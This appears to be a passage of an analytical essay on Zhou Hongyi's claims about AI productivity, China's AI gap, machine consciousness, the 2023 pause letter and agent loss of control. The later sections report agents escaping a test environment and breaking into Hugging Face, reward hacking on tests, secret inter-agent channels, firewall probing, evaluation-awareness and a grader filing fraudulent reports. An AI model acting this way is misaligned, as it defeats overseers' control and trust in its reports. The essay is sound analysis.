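|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) | 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems resolved per hour |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations | About 3% of time saved; no significant effect on pay or hours |
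| Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) | 16 experienced programmers, 246 tasks | Tasks took 19% longer |

The customer-support study is the best evidence for Zhou's claim that models give ordinary people professional skills. The less experienced agents gained the most, apparently because the software passed on the habits of the best agents. The programmers, by contrast, were already experts on their projects. Afterwards, they wrongly believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason not to rely on what users or executives, including Zhou, say about their own productivity.

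All three studies used tools that are now old. In February 2026, METR, the research group behind the programming experiment, estimated that programmers from the original group were now finishing tasks about 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought this was probably an underestimate, because many programmers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The agents of late 2026 are much more capable still, so these numbers are a poor guide to what AI can do for a programmer today.

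They may be a better guide to how slowly companies change. In June 2026, Zhou described companies where everybody used AI coding tools and submitted much more code, but the organisation was no more efficient. Product managers wrote plans with AI, but they still held meetings to approve them and passed them to separate teams of programmers. He compared this to putting the most advanced engine on a horse cart. He wanted companies to merge jobs and remove layers of approval, as he said Anthropic had done.

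Electricity has a similar history. The economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how American factories at first used electric motors to turn the shafts and belts that steam engines had driven. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the work. Zhou's power-plant comparison is therefore compatible with the weak results so far, but it could also be compatible with any weak results for decades. His own timetable of five to ten years makes the claim easier to test, because the gains should be visible by about 2034 at the latest if he was speaking in 2024.

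### How far behind is China?

If models are power plants, a country without its own has to depend on someone else's. This helps explain why Zhou answered the call for a pause in March 2023 by saying that not developing models was the biggest risk (Liu, 2023, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*), and why he kept returning to the gap with the United States.

At the forum that month, he put China two to three years behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eleven days earlier. In June, he withdrew his remark about a two-year lag behind ChatGPT and, according to Lv's report, said Chinese models were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination". Ten days later, *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (Lin Zhijia, 2023) quoted a much harsher view, that Chinese models existed mainly at launch events and weren't ready for commercial use.

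Zhou's March forecast proved more accurate than his June one. In April 2024 he said that open-source models, which he wanted companies to build on, were not yet at GPT-4's level. The South China Morning Post's coverage page *Zhou Hongyi* identifies the release of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as the turning point. V3 came out in December 2024, and DeepSeek reported results comparable to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. So China reached GPT-4's level in about 21 months, slightly sooner than Zhou had predicted in March.

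By then the best American models had improved, so the size of the current gap is a separate question. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that it appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT. In the same article, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, said that open-source Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. That October, Zhou said more cautiously that Chinese models had at least reached the threshold of the world's top tier. Comparisons of public models leave out any models that the leading American companies have built but not released.

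In November 2024 Zhou said that China's remaining gap was mainly in computing power, because of restrictions on chips, and he told TMTPost much the same in October 2026. He suggested training models on American chips for the time being and running them on Chinese ones. He also said that Chinese developers had caught up partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a cheap way to get close to the leader, but it works best when there is a stronger model to learn from, so it may help much less in getting ahead.

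## How the account leads to his warnings about AI

Zhou wanted China to catch up with OpenAI, but he also expected OpenAI's models to become conscious. Shi reported that in February 2023 Zhou said ChatGPT would probably develop a threatening kind of self-awareness in two to three years. At the China Development Forum a month later, Zhou predicted that somewhere between GPT-6 and GPT-8, AI would "develop consciousness and become a new life form", in the translation by China Banking News. He added that models might upgrade themselves, perhaps at an exponential rate, and that people would then face security problems they couldn't predict.

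The press reports give Zhou's premises and conclusion but leave out most of the steps between them. He probably reasoned, roughly, that ChatGPT was the first AI to understand knowledge and that, with hundreds of billions of parameters, it would gain abilities its designers couldn't foresee. By this reasoning, self-awareness might be one of them, and a self-aware system might act for itself.

The inference from surprising abilities to self-awareness is weak. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned a method of addition that no programmer gave it, but that isn't evidence about whether it has experiences. A conscious system also wouldn't necessarily be hostile.

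### The forecasts in 2026

Zhou's forecast period of two to three years ended in February 2026. OpenAI's flagship that October was GPT-6 Astra, so the first model in his second forecast now exists, but GPT-7 and GPT-8 do not yet.

Few experts think that current models are conscious. Lin Zuoquan (2025), in *人工意识* ("Artificial Consciousness"), writes that surveys generally find that the public believes chatbots are conscious and experts believe they aren't. Dreksler, Caviola, Chalmers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found a smaller difference when they asked 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans for probabilities. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%.

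Zhou's timing for conscious AI looks much too early, but many researchers take the possibility seriously. They have no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody can prove that GPT-6 lacks it.

"Self-awareness" can also mean something narrower, such as a model's ability to recognise its own situation. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could often detect when researchers were evaluating them. This doesn't require inner experience, but it matters for safety because a model that detects a test may behave better during the test than elsewhere.

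Zhou's other forecast, that models would upgrade themselves, is harder to judge. He told TMTPost in October that there was no mature method yet for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors, but that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were making progress on it internally. His evidence is the two companies' own statements, which don't show how much of the work AI does itself.

### The pause letter

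At the end of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that studies risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among the hundreds who signed. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that even their creators couldn't understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and they wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies refused.

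Zhou shared much of this worry. Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause* reports that, in a Weibo post on 30 March, he repeated his forecast about GPT-6 to GPT-8 and said that no one had a definitive answer to the security challenges. But he rejected the pause. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) gives his words as "It's too early to worry about the risks."

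Zhou argued that GPT would start an industrial revolution and make countries more competitive, so the greatest security risk for China was a lack of development, as Liu also reported. He said Chinese companies were still about two years behind GPT-4. He also thought that AI's evolution no longer depended on any individual's wishes, and that people working with GPT would become "Homo sapiens 2.0".

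The two-year gap is a poor reason not to worry, because an American GPT-6 that threatened humanity would threaten China too, even if China's own models were weaker. The gap is also a weak reason to oppose the letter, since Chinese companies could have spent the six months catching up with GPT-4 without breaking the pause. Zhou himself said that a halt wouldn't stop China developing its own models.

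He had better grounds for doubting that anyone could stop, since a pause that only careful companies observe gives the others time to overtake them. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, called the proposal unrealistic unless governments stepped in, and thought they would set a terrible precedent by halting a technology they didn't understand. The signatories had asked for government action, so the dispute was partly about whether governments could intervene well.

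Zhou's position makes sense if he believed that dangerous AI was coming whatever China did, and that China would be safer with its own. But his position is very hard to reconcile with "too early to worry", because in February he had forecast that the threat could be as little as two years away. He also had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, since he had demonstrated 360's prototype chatbot the day before, as Yicai Global reported.

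A year later, Zhou told China Daily that he would propose national security standards for large models and evaluations to prevent people from misusing them, according to 360's digest of his March 2024 interviews. The dangers he described, deepfake fraud and attacks on political and national-security systems, come from people rather than from conscious machines. In another interview in the digest, he added that if China neglected the security of its models, it might later face restrictions in international competition. His standards and evaluations resemble what the pause letter's signatories wanted, but he wanted development to continue in the meantime.

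### Loss of control without consciousness

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people in China compared this to the machine uprisings of science fiction, and Zhou himself had spread a very similar fear in 2023. This time, according to 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026), he replied that the models had not become self-aware. He called the incident a typical case of goal-driven loss of control, in which an agent has no malice but behaves unpredictably.

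He made the full argument to TMTPost in October, saying that AI is certain to get out of control and that the only question is how much harm it will do. He compared it to a pet that escapes, which is merely lost if it is a mouse but can kill its owner if it is a tiger.

Zhou starts with four facts that make AI more like the tiger:

- Models have become agents, which can operate factories and city systems through software, so their mistakes can do physical damage.
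- Models such as Mythos find software flaws cheaply and faster than people can, including some that people miss. Every attack needs a way in, and once an agent has found one, it can easily write the code to use it.
- Developers can build hackers' experience into an agent and copy it. A human hacker who scores 100 is rare, but someone could run a thousand agents that score 80, and they never sleep.
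- AI is starting to improve itself. Zhou compares it to a virus, which people can't eradicate because it evolves in response to each new drug.

Zhou concedes that these facts show only that AI could do a lot of damage, so he also explains why it would. Criminals can misuse a model, and a model can make random errors, such as hallucinations. He thinks people can guard against both to some extent. He worries most about agents that use any available means to reach a goal, a tendency he blames on reinforcement learning.

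Zhou argues that an agent is useless without a goal, but that a strong enough goal overrides the moral rules developers add in training. He likens those rules to political-education classes, and the agents to respectable people in a disaster film who loot supermarkets within a week of losing power and water. If an agent needs ten steps to finish a job, one of them may conflict with human interests even though nobody asked for anything harmful. In 360's tests, agents that found the answers in another folder turned to those first. When the company tried OpenClaw on its internal network, some agents probed the firewall or tried to manipulate a database, probably as a means to some ordinary task.

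In Zhou's extreme case, an AI told to make ballpoint pens runs out of materials and decides to eliminate humans because they compete for resources. He attributes the story to American science fiction, but it closely resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paper clips.

None of this requires consciousness, and the basic problem hardly requires understanding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. The program had no knowledge of the world outside its game. It behaved this way because its reward didn't quite match what its designers wanted.

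Understanding affects how much harm such a system can do. The boat could only cheat at its game, while an agent that has learned how passwords, networks and grading programs work has far more ways to cheat. Zhou's idea that models encode human knowledge still supports his warning, because an agent can use that knowledge to find a route its designers never considered. The risk of random error also follows from his account, whereas misuse requires only a capable tool and a person with bad intentions.

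Zhou hasn't entirely given up the older idea. In the same interview he mentioned a report about a "pain vector", in which users insulted a model to breaking point and it suddenly dropped its restraints. He acknowledged that one could say models have no emotions, but thought there was a deeper philosophical question behind this.

### Are such failures certain?

OpenAI's incidents strongly support Zhou's claim that goals can lead agents astray. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. They involved agents that ignored instructions or took actions their developers hadn't authorised. In some cases a model's written reasoning included a question about whether an action was ethical or permitted, and the model then took the action anyway. This fits Zhou's view that a goal can override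 a model's moral training.

OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face incident is also close to his. The main cause was reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The agents were trying to look up the answers to their test. OpenAI also found that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another through a channel they weren't supposed to have.

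Simple arithmetic shows why impossible tasks are so risky when developers train models on them. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability *h* and earns a reward of 1. Suppose also that cheating always produces the right answer, but the grader catches a fraction *d* of cheats and gives them nothing. Cheating then earns 1 − *d* on average, so training favours it whenever

1 − *d* > *h*

If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time and the grader catches 60% of cheats, cheating is rewarded 40% of the time and honest work only 30%. On an impossible task, honest work is never rewarded, so cheating is still the better strategy even if the grader catches 99% of cheats. Developers can change this by punishing the cheats they catch or by rewarding a model for admitting that it can't do the task.

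There is evidence that something like this happened. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the incident, and that training had reinforced the cheating. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, gave the same explanation, saying that the scoring program still rewards cheating it fails to detect.

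The agents kept going even after they had the answers. Most of them wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers, so they continued their intrusion for days without improving their scores. Zhou is right that such behaviour can be very hard to predict from the goal alone.

But developers can fix bad training, so "inevitable" is too strong a word for this cause. In the forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critic blames OpenAI's own choices and cites an earlier failure, when the company trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and got a model that flattered people. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

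Even if developers made such failures rare, a modest version of Zhou's claim would survive. If an agent misbehaves with probability *r* in each tempting situation, and the situations are independent, its chance of misbehaving at least once in *n* of them is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* were, for example, 3%, the chance of at least one failure would be about 26% over ten situations and about 95% over a hundred. So when companies run millions of agents, even a very low rate makes some failures almost certain.

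It doesn't follow that any given agent will fail, or that a failure will be serious. Zhou partly accepts this. He told TMTPost that loss of control probably wouldn't have very grave results today, and that uncertainty was the greatest danger. His certainty about loss of control is much less alarming than it sounds, because he includes small failures. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often it fails and how much damage each failure could do, and Zhou's argument includes no estimate of either.

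### Zhou's suspicion of American companies

Zhou thinks American AI companies exaggerate these dangers for their own benefit. In October, he said that Chinese open-source models had overtaken American ones in use, and that American companies had responded by talking about recursive self-improvement and claiming that AGI had arrived. He said they then tried to prove it with stories of dangerous models, and joked that a company would now be embarrassed to claim AGI unless its model had got out of control or done some hacking.

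He accused the companies of speeding up AI development while calling for it to slow down. He thought they wanted the US government to impose rules so strict that newcomers couldn't catch up, as the nuclear powers had done with non-proliferation. He thought they also wanted tougher sanctions on China to slow its open-source work. He noted that Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the campaign, Huang because he profits from selling chips to everyone.

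Zhou told TMTPost that loss of control was not a lie, though many of the stories about it were less extraordinary than the Americans claimed. He said those stories could come true in two or three years if self-improvement proved powerful, the same interval he gave in February 2023. Some people in China are more sceptical than Zhou. They dismiss AI safety as a second "Star Wars", after the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, and want China to ignore it.

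His suspicion about motives is reasonable, since a company that is ahead can gain from rules that burden its rivals. But the Hugging Face incident was more than a publicity story. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced its own involvement, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published a separate report. OpenAI also missed many of the 19 cases on its list for months, which reflects poorly on the company.

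OpenAI also delayed its own work, pausing training of its Astra model for two weeks and putting a larger training run on hold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down". The delays suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously, though it may also welcome rules for its competitors.

The same suspicion applies to Zhou, whose company sells defences against AI attacks. He attended the World AI Conference in July 2026, where he warned about agents as a "new species", as a representative of security companies, according to 证券时报's *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026*. The 新浪网 article on the Hugging Face incident moves from his warning to 360's products, and says the company's flaw-finding system has found more than 6,000 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed nearly 200. Zhou mocks American companies for using their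 models' hacking skills as proof of progress, but 360 promotes its own system, which the Chinese press calls the "Chinese Mythos", in much the same way. He proposes using AI to guard AI, although the most recent case on OpenAI's list involved an AI grader that tried to submit fraudulent reports.
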